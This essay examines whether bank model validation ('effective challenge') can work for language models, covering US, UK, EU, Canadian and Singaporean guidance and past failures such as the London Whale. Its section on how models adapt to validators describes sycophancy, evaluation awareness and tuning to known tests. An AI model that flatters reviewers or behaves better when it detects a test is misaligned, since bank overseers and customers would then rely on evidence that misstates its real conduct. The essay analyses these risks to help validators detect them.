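# Can independent challenge validate AI systems that adapt to their validators?

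## What is independent challenge, and what does it assume about a model?

Independent challenge means that people who did not build a model examine it, understand it well enough to find its faults, and have the standing to get them corrected. Banks practise it because models help them decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much money to set aside against losses. US bank supervisors have published their expectations of it since 2011 under the name "effective challenge".

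Independent challenge developed around models that return the same answer to anyone who enters the same data. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different people different answers, and can respond differently to a test than to a customer. Whether challenge can still produce sound evidence about an LLM depends on what validators could assume about the older models.

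### Who does what in a bank

In bank supervision, a model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, which can be wrong even when all the arithmetic is right. *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), lists uses that include pricing, lending decisions, fraud detection and estimates of credit losses. A spreadsheet that adds up a column of loans is not a model, since its output is certain.

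Model risk is the possibility that a wrong or misused model will lead to losses or bad decisions. Misuse is easy to overlook. For example, a lender may apply a sound model of salaried borrowers to freelancers, who never appeared in the model's data.

The developer builds the model. The user, often a lending or trading team, relies on its output. The validator checks a model they did not build. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) lists the validator's tasks as comparing the specification with the code, probing the model's limits, testing its results and writing up findings. Internal audit, a separate department, checks that validation took place on time and that the validators had the skill, standing and incentives to report bad news. It does not repeat the validator's tests. Supervisors are public authorities that examine banks. They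 are the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and the OCC in the US, the European Central Bank in the euro area, and the Prudential Regulation Authority in the UK.

Users challenge models too, and they know the business. But the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) points out that their challenge is one-sided, because people seldom dispute a result that works in their favour. For example, a sales team whose bonuses grow with lending has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many applicants. Models therefore also need a validator with no stake in the results.

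### The guidance of 2011 and its replacement

Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. In it, the two agencies defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

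Incentives come from separating challengers from developers, and from pay and a culture that welcomes questions. The agencies saw independence as a way to give validators a reason to look for faults, not as valuable for its own sake. Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Validators may learn from the developer but cannot rely only on the developer's word. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. The agencies suggested that a record of cases in which validation changed a model or its use would be a practical sign of influence.

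Nagaraj and Lee (2026) go further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they hold that the whole exercise is worthless if any one ingredient is missing. This seems right, because a brilliant validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch may find reasons to pass it, and an honest validator without standing may be ignored.

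On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which leaves generative AI, and so LLMs, out of its scope. For the models it does cover, these are the main differences:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software fall outside |
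| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence to stay objective, organisational standing and influence |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Reach | All banks under the two agencies, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets; non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |

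In 2026 the agencies kept the 2011 text on competence and influence almost unchanged, but they changed the approach to incentives. In 2011 they wanted validators to have a reason to find faults, and treated separation, pay and culture as ways to provide one. In 2026 they called for independence directly, but only as much as objectivity needs, and they dropped the passages on validators' pay and explicit authority to escalate findings. They also stated that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

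Some of this dates from 2011, when the agencies already wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. They allowed developers to do some validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and ran additional tests. Judging by actions and outcomes makes sense because a validation department with an impeccable reporting line can still treat its work as a formality. But rigour is harder to see from outside than an organisation chart, and it is most likely to slip when a finding would delay a profitable product, which is when separation matters most. SR 26-2 gives each bank more room to decide how much separation it needs.

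### What a validator does with a scorecard

In both documents, validation has three components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A credit scorecard shows how they work. Suppose a bank gives each personal loan applicant points for payment history, debt relative to income and years in their current job, then converts the total into a probability that the applicant will default (stop repaying) within twelve months.

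To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design. They read the developer's documentation, question the choice of each variable and check that the past borrowers in the data resemble the people now applying. They then rebuild the scorecard from the same data. If the rebuilt version assigns different points, either the documentation is incomplete or the code contains an error. The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. A few dollars more of income should barely change the probability of default, and a jump would suggest that the model is unstable.

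Outcomes analysis compares the scorecard's forecasts with what borrowers later did. Say the bank has made 10,000 loans in each of three risk groups, and a year has passed:

| Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Range that chance would explain | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 to 120 | 130 |
| 4% | 400 | 362 to 438 | 520 |
| 8% | 800 | 747 to 853 | 1,040 |

The range covers about 95% of cases if borrowers default independently of one another. For *n* loans with default probability *p*, it is *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)). The scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly, because the groups it marks as riskier do default more often, but defaults run 30% above its forecast in every group. A validator who tested only the ranking would have passed it, which is why the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a variety of tests. The validator then looks for the cause, because the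 remedy depends on it. Perhaps a recession hit all borrowers together, in which case defaults were not independent and the range was too narrow. Or perhaps the bank loosened its lending standards after the developer collected the data.

Ongoing monitoring continues the checks while the scorecard is in use. The validator reruns last month's applications and checks that the live system produced the right scores, that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody changed the code without recording it. They also count overrides, cases where loan officers set the score aside. If overrides are frequent, or lead to better results than following the scores would have, the model probably needs revision.

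### The unstated assumption

These steps don't depend on who carries them out. A score is a function of the application data, *y* = *f*(*x*), and the validator's name, opinions and purpose are not part of *x*. An applicant's predicted default rate of 4% stays the same whether the developer, a hostile validator or an examiner from the OCC runs the model. The validator can therefore treat a rerun as representative of how the model scores applicants at the branch, and when two people with opposite expectations get the same score, their agreement is evidence of how the model behaves.

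The agencies did not state this assumption in either document, and for scorecards they didn't need to. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) points to a related assumption, that a validated model's outputs stay stable between reviews. This criticism of SR 11-7 is a little harsh, because the agencies expected models to change and wanted banks to validate every material change. But a bank can validate only the changes it knows about, which for its own scorecard means all of them.

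### How language models differ

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected calculations. Developers train it on huge collections of text instead of writing its rules by hand, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Developers then usually refine the model by having people compare alternative answers and training it further to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, so this step can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

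The prompt is the user's request. The context is everything the model processes when it answers, including the prompt, the conversation so far, any attached documents and instructions from whoever runs the service. The model uses the context to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws a token other than the most likely one. Even a temperature of zero does not make the output fully repeatable in practice, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

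*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) reports a small lending experiment in which Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite classified the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 a year and no missed payments. The experiment's rules put such a borrower in the medium-risk class if the debt ratio is between 30% and 50%. This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the right answer is "medium". The model was given five wordings of the question, with 100 runs at each setting, and how often it wrongly answered "high" depended strongly on the wording. Telling it to review the ratio first did not reliably help. Under one wording, some answers opened with "high risk" and corrected this a few lines later, so a validator who recorded only the first line would report a different error rate from one who read to the end.

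Randomness alone does not prevent validation. With 100 runs, a validator can estimate the share of wrong answers to within about ten percentage points, much as they would estimate a default rate, and more runs narrow the margin. Context is harder to handle. The validator must now assess a probability, *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*, *v*), instead of a function, *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the borrower's data, *c* is everything else in the context and *v* is the version of the model. Repeating the test averages out the random draw but does not correct for a *c* or a *v* that differs between the test and daily use.

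### Three kinds of adaptation

A language model can adapt to its validators in three ways. Its answers can follow a view the reviewer has stated or change when the context shows signs of a test. Its developer can also tune the next version to known tests or reviewers' feedback.

A reviewer's stated opinion can influence a model's answer. A validator who writes "I think this borrower is high risk, do you agree?" has added an opinion to the context but no evidence. If the answer moves towards "high", the validator may mistake their own view for confirmation. This tendency is called sycophancy, and researchers have measured it in many models. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found a similar but harmless effect when they asked the same Google model for the best album ever. At the lowest temperature, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs, in 74% when the user had called the album overrated,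 and in none when the user had said they disliked it. This is harmless because a recommendation should reflect the listener's taste. In a credit review, the same tendency would lead the model to admit error to a sceptical validator and reassure a friendly one, on identical facts. The model should take new facts into account, such as a missed payment the reviewer mentions, but its answer shouldn't change without them.

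The context can also show a model that it is being tested. Test cases tend to have round numbers, tidy facts and a request for a one-word answer, while real loan files are long and messy. The ability to tell the two apart is called evaluation awareness. It is harmless by itself, but if the model is more careful when a case looks like a test, the validator measures better work than customers will receive. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that the style of a model's language changes when the context suggests an institutional evaluation, and that it also differs depending on whether the observer is a human or another AI. This is enough to put the assumption in doubt, even though a change in style does not establish a change in decisions. Nagaraj and Lee think that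 effective challenge otherwise carries over to AI systems, but they find "no banking analogue" for a system that behaves differently under test.

Developers tune a model between versions, outside any conversation. If a validator reports twenty prompts that the model answers wrongly, and the developer trains the next version on them, that version may pass all twenty and still fail on another. Bank validators know a milder form of this problem, because a scorecard's developer can keep adjusting it until it does well on data set aside for testing. For that reason, the Federal Reserve and OCC refused to accept such results as a substitute for comparison with later outcomes. Nobody can tune a scorecard to defaults that have not happened yet. Much of an LLM's output, such as a summary of a loan file, has no later outcome to compare it with, so the validator depends more on tests that a developer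 can tune the model to.

The bank may not even notice that the version has changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that vendors acknowledge in their documentation that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Last year's validation may therefore describe a model no longer in service, though such drift doesn't prove that anyone tuned the model to a test. Nagaraj and Lee would have the model revalidated whenever its version changes, but this will be of little use if the validator can only rerun the old tests.

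## Do current bank rules require independent challenge of language models?

US rules do not require independent challenge of language models. Since April 2026 the federal guidance on model risk has excluded LLMs, and each bank decides who should challenge them and how thoroughly. LLMs still get some supervision, because banks must operate safely and examiners ask about AI. The UK expects banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to have their models independently validated, whatever the technology. Canada and Singapore have issued guidelines that cover LLMs and take effect from 2027.

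### What SR 26-2 covers and how much force it has

SR 26-2, which the OCC sent to its banks as Bulletin 2026-13, is guidance, so it describes practices that supervisors consider sound but does not bind banks as a regulation would. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A footnote still lets supervisors intervene over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Broadly, an unsafe or unsound practice is conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss. Suppose a bank lets an LLM approve business loans without any validation, and the LLM approves hundreds of borrowers who cannot repay. An examiner could not criticise the bank for ignoring SR 26-2, but could argue that the lending was unsafe. However, the examiner would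 have to show the danger, and could not do so just by pointing out that nobody had validated the LLM.

That argument probably became harder to make in August 2026, when the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised new standards for examiners. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, which Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts with concerns about process and documentation. Independent challenge is a process that mainly produces documentation, so if a bank skips it and has not yet lost money, an examiner may struggle to present the omission as a material financial risk. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners because of the risks from AI,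 according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Another footnote excludes both generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps and can take actions such as sending a payment. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". They wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover, but did not say those controls should include independent challenge. Other kinds of machine learning remain in scope. The guidance therefore covers a machine learning model that estimates an applicant's probability of default, but not an LLM that reads the same application and recommends a decision, even though the LLM is harder to validate.

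Many systems will combine the two. For example, an LLM might read an applicant's payslips and pass the income figure to an ordinary scorecard. The agencies did not discuss this case, but they listed input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. The scorecard's validator therefore has good reason to test how accurately the LLM reads payslips, even though no federal guidance calls for validating the LLM itself.

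The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion asset threshold if it relies on many complex models or does business that community banks usually don't. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew several older documents, including its examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Examiners therefore lost much of the supporting detail along with SR 11-7.

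The agencies presented the exclusion as an interim position and said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information invites comments from banks and the public, often as a first step towards new guidance. The law firm Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) also quotes the OCC's warning about "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", which suggests that the OCC saw no settled method to endorse. There was no sign of the request by early December 2026, more than seven months after the agencies announced it.

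### The OCC's framework for examiners

The closest thing to federal guidance on LLMs is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the agency issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, so the term would cover even a chatbot that drafts emails. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved the text.

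The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no expectations for banks. Banks do not have to use it to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported. Banks will probably read it closely anyway to prepare for examiners' questions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

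As an overarching principle, the OCC suggests that a bank may need tighter limits on what an AI system can do, more direct human oversight and "more independent validation" where the system's failure or misuse could do more harm. Technical sophistication matters less than potential harm. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

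This is a reasonable way to ration validators' time, but drafts can matter more than the example implies. Suppose a loan officer asks an LLM to draft a memo for a credit committee and mentions that the borrower looks sound. If the LLM adopts the officer's view, the committee may mistake the memo for a second opinion. A bank that had classed the tool as drafting assistance might never have tested whether it does this.

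The framework has sixteen components, and three of them bear directly on challenge. On model risk management, according to Morrison Foerster, the OCC considers that some of the established principles may be instructive for generative AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to several factors, including:

- the potential consequences of the use;
- how fast the system changes;
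- the randomness of its answers; and
- the bank's reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

These factors could support more validation or less. If a vendor updates a model every month, a validator could ask to test it every month. The business could reply that a full independent review is impossible at that pace and propose something lighter. The OCC's wording allows both positions, so the outcome may depend on who has more influence inside the bank.

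Similarly, in the testing component, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests depend on how material the use is. The third component puts internal audit and independent challenge under one heading, in a group about evidence that controls work. Model risk management, which includes validation, is in a different group. Internal audit does not test models itself, so if a bank took the shared heading to mean that audit could provide the challenge, nobody might test the LLM's answers.

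State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

### What examiners were asking in mid-2026

Examiners did not wait for a framework. By July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, who drew on a Reuters report with three sources. The agencies treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not demand specific practices. They wanted to know:

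- what technical limits a bank places on a model's behaviour, and how human review works;
- whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency, who has the power to step in, and what the backup plan is;
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's own, and how the bank would leave a compromised vendor; and
- whether AI tools use data that nobody authorised them to use.

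The reported questions are sensible, but they concern the controls around a model. None is about who tested the model's answers, or whether that person was independent of the team that wanted to use it. A kill switch helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and reviewers may not notice one in an LLM that gives each of them the answers they expect.

Tolomia also reported that examiners were stretching existing tools, including those for model risk, to cover AI. This is in tension with SR 26-2, which had excluded generative AI from the model risk guidance less than three months earlier. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, acknowledged in May that banks were relying on existing frameworks and called for an assessment of whether supervisory guidance was "fit for the future". Scrutiny seems to have grown since then. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026),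 in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

### What banks do

The best available evidence on bank practice is a survey of 13 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, covered in *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026). Risk.net reported on its *Risk Management* page that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated LLMs by default. The other eleven, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. The sample is small, and "by default" does not indicate how rigorous the validation was.

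The exclusion cannot have caused the gap, because Xiao's article appeared on 13 April 2026, four days before SR 26-2, and these banks were describing what they did while SR 11-7 was still in force. A later Risk.net comment, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, explains that most banks had avoided validation by classifying Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant built on an OpenAI model, as a productivity tool. SR 11-7 applied to models, so a tool that was not a model needed no validation.

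Some bankers defend this on principle. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that Copilot should not be validated because "You cannot validate a foundation model" (a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks). But Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citi, proposed in a *Journal of Operational Risk* paper that both the generative AI system and each application built on it be classified as models and formally validated before use. He based this on tests whose results he withheld as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the validation uncovered.

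The two disagree less than it seems. Sharma accepts that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, and that validation of an LLM application cannot be exhaustive. He wants validation to expose a system's weaknesses so that other controls, including human review and a library of approved prompts, can deal with them. The prompt library addresses part of the problem of context. If staff can use only a fixed instruction to summarise a loan file, the validator can test that instruction and be more confident that daily use will resemble the test. The validator has no such assurance with Copilot when staff can type anything, including their own opinion of the borrower. A validator can therefore say much more about a narrow application than about a general assistant, even when both run on the same foundation model.

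Banks also disagree about who should be responsible for AI risk. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that assigns it to specialised model risk teams and another that has senior leadership oversee it across the enterprise. Senior leaders have the authority but can't supply the technical skill that effective challenge requires. Testing is also becoming more automated. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost one-third of banks in a Risk.net study had partly automated their tests of generative AI, though few let an LLM judge support sign-off without a human.

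### Rules outside the United States

Supervisors in other major financial centres have not copied the American exclusion. The main UK document is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a guide to internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has issued *Guideline E-23* for banks and insurers. Singapore's central bank published guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

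| | Status in December 2026 | Are LLMs covered? | What it asks about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024, for firms with approval to use internal models for capital | Yes, if they count as models that inform business decisions | Independent validation is one of five principles |
| Euro area: ECB guide | In use; last revised in July 2025 | Only as part of a model for capital requirements | Validators separate from developers, in separate units at the largest banks |
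| Canada: E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Yes, if they count as models; all technologies | Separate roles for reviewing and approving a model |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | Issued on 7 October 2026; first requirements apply from 7 October 2027 | Yes, all forms of AI | Headline expectations stress clear accountability |

SS1/23 is the broadest of the rules already in effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies it to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology", including those bought from vendors. It gives no exemption for generative AI. But a bank must first accept that an LLM is a model and that it informs a decision. A UK bank could make the same argument that kept Copilot out of validation in the US, at least for tools that only draft text.

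The ECB guide is much narrower. It explains how the ECB applies EU law on internal models, and the 2025 revision added a chapter on machine learning. The guide does not cover a chatbot that answers customers' questions, but it could cover an LLM that extracts data for a credit loss model, because the bank has to defend the data as well as the calculation.

In Canada, OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that E-23 will apply to all types of models. Under the guideline, the reviewer examines a model's soundness, inputs, assumptions and performance, and a separate approver, often a committee, can authorize its use. OSFI adds that the reviewer might also advise the developer on what a model is suitable for. This advice can prevent mistakes early, but a reviewer who helped choose an LLM's task may find it harder to conclude later that the choice was wrong. The approver offers some protection if they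 do more than endorse the review.

In a letter about the guideline, OSFI also said that banks should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed after approval, and should ensure that third-party models are validated in line with their risk. A vendor's LLM often changes because the vendor has replaced it, without any learning from the bank's data. A bank that wrote its criteria only for self-learning would miss this more common kind of change.

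Singapore's guidelines cover AI as such, so their scope does not depend on what counts as a model. Requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over the life of an AI system from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reported that the central bank will consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful.

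Where these rules call for independence, they mean separation between people, either because the validator does not work for the developer or because the person who approves a model did not review it. This protects the validator's judgement from pressure from colleagues, but not from an LLM's sycophancy.

### Arguments over the exclusion

The main argument for the US exclusion is that SR 11-7 did not fit LLMs. A bank cannot assess the conceptual soundness of an LLM that an outside company trained and keeps secret, and outcomes analysis has little to measure when the output is a summary or a draft. If the agencies had extended the old tests to LLMs, banks might have written long reports on the wrong questions or called more systems productivity tools. Banks can now focus on where harm is most likely, for example by having a person approve every payment an agent proposes. Volume is another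 reason for the exclusion, since *Risk Management* describes banks facing hundreds or even thousands of new LLM applications.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks supervisors can manage without new rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The reports from mid-2026 support him to a degree, because examiners were asking detailed questions without an AI rulebook.

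Critics reply that the agencies removed one standard without supplying another. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it effectively challenges generative AI. It argues that SR 26-2 lets the bank choose its answer but that the bank still needs one. It adds that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither was designed to challenge what managers wanted to believe. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, advises banks to build their programmes around the risk rather than the footnote. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to legislate in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

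SR 11-7 fit LLMs poorly, which justified new tests but was a weaker reason to drop the expectation of challenge. Challenge means that objective experts can get a model changed, and that doesn't require the model to give the same answer twice. The agencies could have kept the principle for LLMs and left the methods to banks, much as the UK does. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a launch could cite a federal document that every senior manager knew. For an LLM, the validator can now cite only the bank's own policy, which the managers who want the launch may be able to rewrite.

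The rules have not become much clearer either. In its comments to the White House, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, complained that a lack of regulatory clarity created barriers. Banks now know that SR 26-2 does not apply to LLMs, but they don't know what an examiner would accept in its place. According to *Model Risk*, another part of Risk.net's study, most banks expect supervision of model risk to ease in the US and tighten in Europe. A bank that operates in both may validate to the stricter standard everywhere or keep two standards for the same LLM.

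The exclusion could still lead to a better rule. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* notes that SR 11-7 began as industry practice, which supervisors let mature before they wrote it down. They could do the same with the methods that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and others are developing. To choose among them, supervisors would need to know which methods find real faults in LLMs, and Sharma's unpublished tests suggest that banks won't volunteer this. The delayed request for information would be an obvious way to ask.

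## What have supervisors found when they examined challenge in banks?

Supervisors have often found challenge to be weak, even for models that give everyone the same answer. The largest examination, in the euro area between 2016 and 2021, found problems in every part that covered validation. In the US, the failures at JPMorgan Chase and Silicon Valley Bank show what can happen when nobody stops a convenient change to a model. There is less evidence on AI, and it is newer and mostly from the UK.

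### The ECB's review of bank models

Large European banks can calculate their capital requirements with their own models if the supervisor approves. A bank whose models estimate less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to prefer low estimates. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that banks' models produced different results for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2016 the ECB set out to check the models.

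The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of the banks the ECB supervises directly. The investigations covered credit risk, market risk (losses when prices move) and counterparty credit risk (losses when the other party to a derivatives contract defaults while owing the bank money). Teams of ECB staff, national supervisors and outside specialists used the same data requests and inspection methods in every investigation. ECB staff and a second national authority usually checked each draft report for consistency.

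The teams recorded over 5,800 findings (deficiencies that need supervisory attention) and rated about 30% of them severe. The ECB let banks keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions restricted or modified how a bank could use one. Together with the model changes it approved, these restrictions added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets the models covered. Capital requirements are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so the models had been understating how much capital the banks needed.

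The ECB separately reviewed "general topics" at 55 banks, which meant the organisation around their credit risk models. For this it relied on questionnaires, documents and short visits. The results for internal validation were:

| | Formal findings | Lesser deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A clear breach of the rules, which the bank must correct | A practice out of line with the ECB's reading of the rules |
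| Total | 45, at 21 banks | 639, across all 55 banks |
| Internal validation | 14 (31%) | 88 (14%) |
| Rank among eight topics | First | Fourth, after model use, governance and model changes |

Validation accounted for a much larger share of the clear breaches than of the lesser deviations. Banks often lacked some of the necessary analyses, or lacked numerical thresholds for tests such as back-testing. Without thresholds, a validator can record a poor result without having to call it a failure. Some banks were also not organised in a way that secured their validators' independence.

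Management Solutions' *Status update on TRIM* (2018), a consultancy's summary of an ECB letter, gives interim figures on how common some of the breaches were. Of the 21 banks that received formal decisions, four (19%) did not strictly separate validators from staff who developed or monitored models, and three (14%) gave validation too few resources to be robust. These are about 7% and 5% of the 55 banks that the ECB reviewed, so outright breaches of this kind were uncommon. A shortage of resources in internal audit, which checks on the validators, was much more common. The ECB raised it with 36% of the 55 banks, though in letters and not in binding decisions.

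The worst results came from counterparty credit risk. All eight banks with approved models had at least one finding on validation, and five had a severe one. Validation accounted for 60 of the 236 findings in this area, more than any other topic, and governance came second with 51.

These models are so technical that developers still ran most of the back-testing and benchmarking, while validators reviewed the results. The ECB judged that validators did not challenge this work enough at four of the eight banks, which are few but include every bank with such a model. In 2011, the US agencies allowed developers to do this testing if an independent party reviewed it critically, but the ECB's experience suggests that critical review is hard when developers understand the model much better than validators do. Banks may face the same difficulty with LLMs.

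### How much the findings prove

A finding means that a bank breached a rule, not that it lost money, and the number of findings depends on how detailed the rules are and how closely examiners look. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because countries had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear. A bank could therefore have received a finding even after following its national supervisor's advice for years.

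Examiners also could not review every credit risk model, so they selected the largest and those that seemed to perform poorly. They judged performance partly from the bank's own validation, so a bank with candid validators may have drawn more attention, and more findings, than one whose validators kept quiet. This bias doesn't affect the counterparty credit risk results, where the ECB investigated every bank with an approved model.

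Successful challenge is also hard for examiners to see. If a validator persuades a developer to drop a bad variable before launch, an examiner who arrives two years later finds a sound model and perhaps a brief mention of the change in a report. And the review had no comparison group of banks without validators. It can show where challenge was weak, but not how many errors challenge prevented.

The ECB thought that weaknesses in governance and validation were generally "secondary drivers" of the differences in measured risk, behind banks' modelling choices, although it said it could not demonstrate this. If the ECB was right, better validation departments might have done little to reduce those differences.

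But modelling choices and validation are hard to separate, because validators are supposed to catch bad modelling choices. Among investigations of models of loans to households and small firms, 67% produced a severe finding on the probability of default. Of those that examined loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower stops paying, 95% produced a severe finding on it. These models were already in use, so the bank's validators had either missed the fault or failed to get it corrected, unless it came from a new reading of the rules that they could not have foreseen. The findings about models are therefore probably better evidence of weak challenge than the findings about validation departments.

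### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Rival traders nicknamed one of the office's traders the London Whale because his positions were so large.

The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. In January 2012 it broke this limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) states that senior management temporarily raised the bank-wide limit because it anticipated a lower VaR from a new model that was nearly ready, and that the "independent Model Review Group" approved this model in late January. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132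 million to $66 million, and the traders kept adding to their positions until late March.

Part of the model's calculation was wrong. To measure volatility, the model needed the relative change in certain rates, such as the estimated chance that a company would default. If a rate moves from *a* to *b*, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the two:

(*b* − *a*) / ((*a* + *b*) / 2)

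According to the bank's own task force, which published its full report in January 2013, the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

The second result is always half the first. For example, a rise from 2% to 3% is a relative change of 40%, but the spreadsheet would have recorded 20%. The task force could not determine how much this error alone had lowered the VaR. A validator who rebuilt the calculation from the developer's description, as in the scorecard example, would have had a good chance of finding it.

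The reviewers had noticed that something like this could happen. Drawing on the task force's report, CFO, a magazine for finance executives, wrote that the group found the VaR calculation ran on spreadsheets and was "error prone". The group approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. The office never did, and the task force found that nobody had followed up. It also found that the group had required only limited back-testing, and saw some evidence that pressure from the business had hurried the review.

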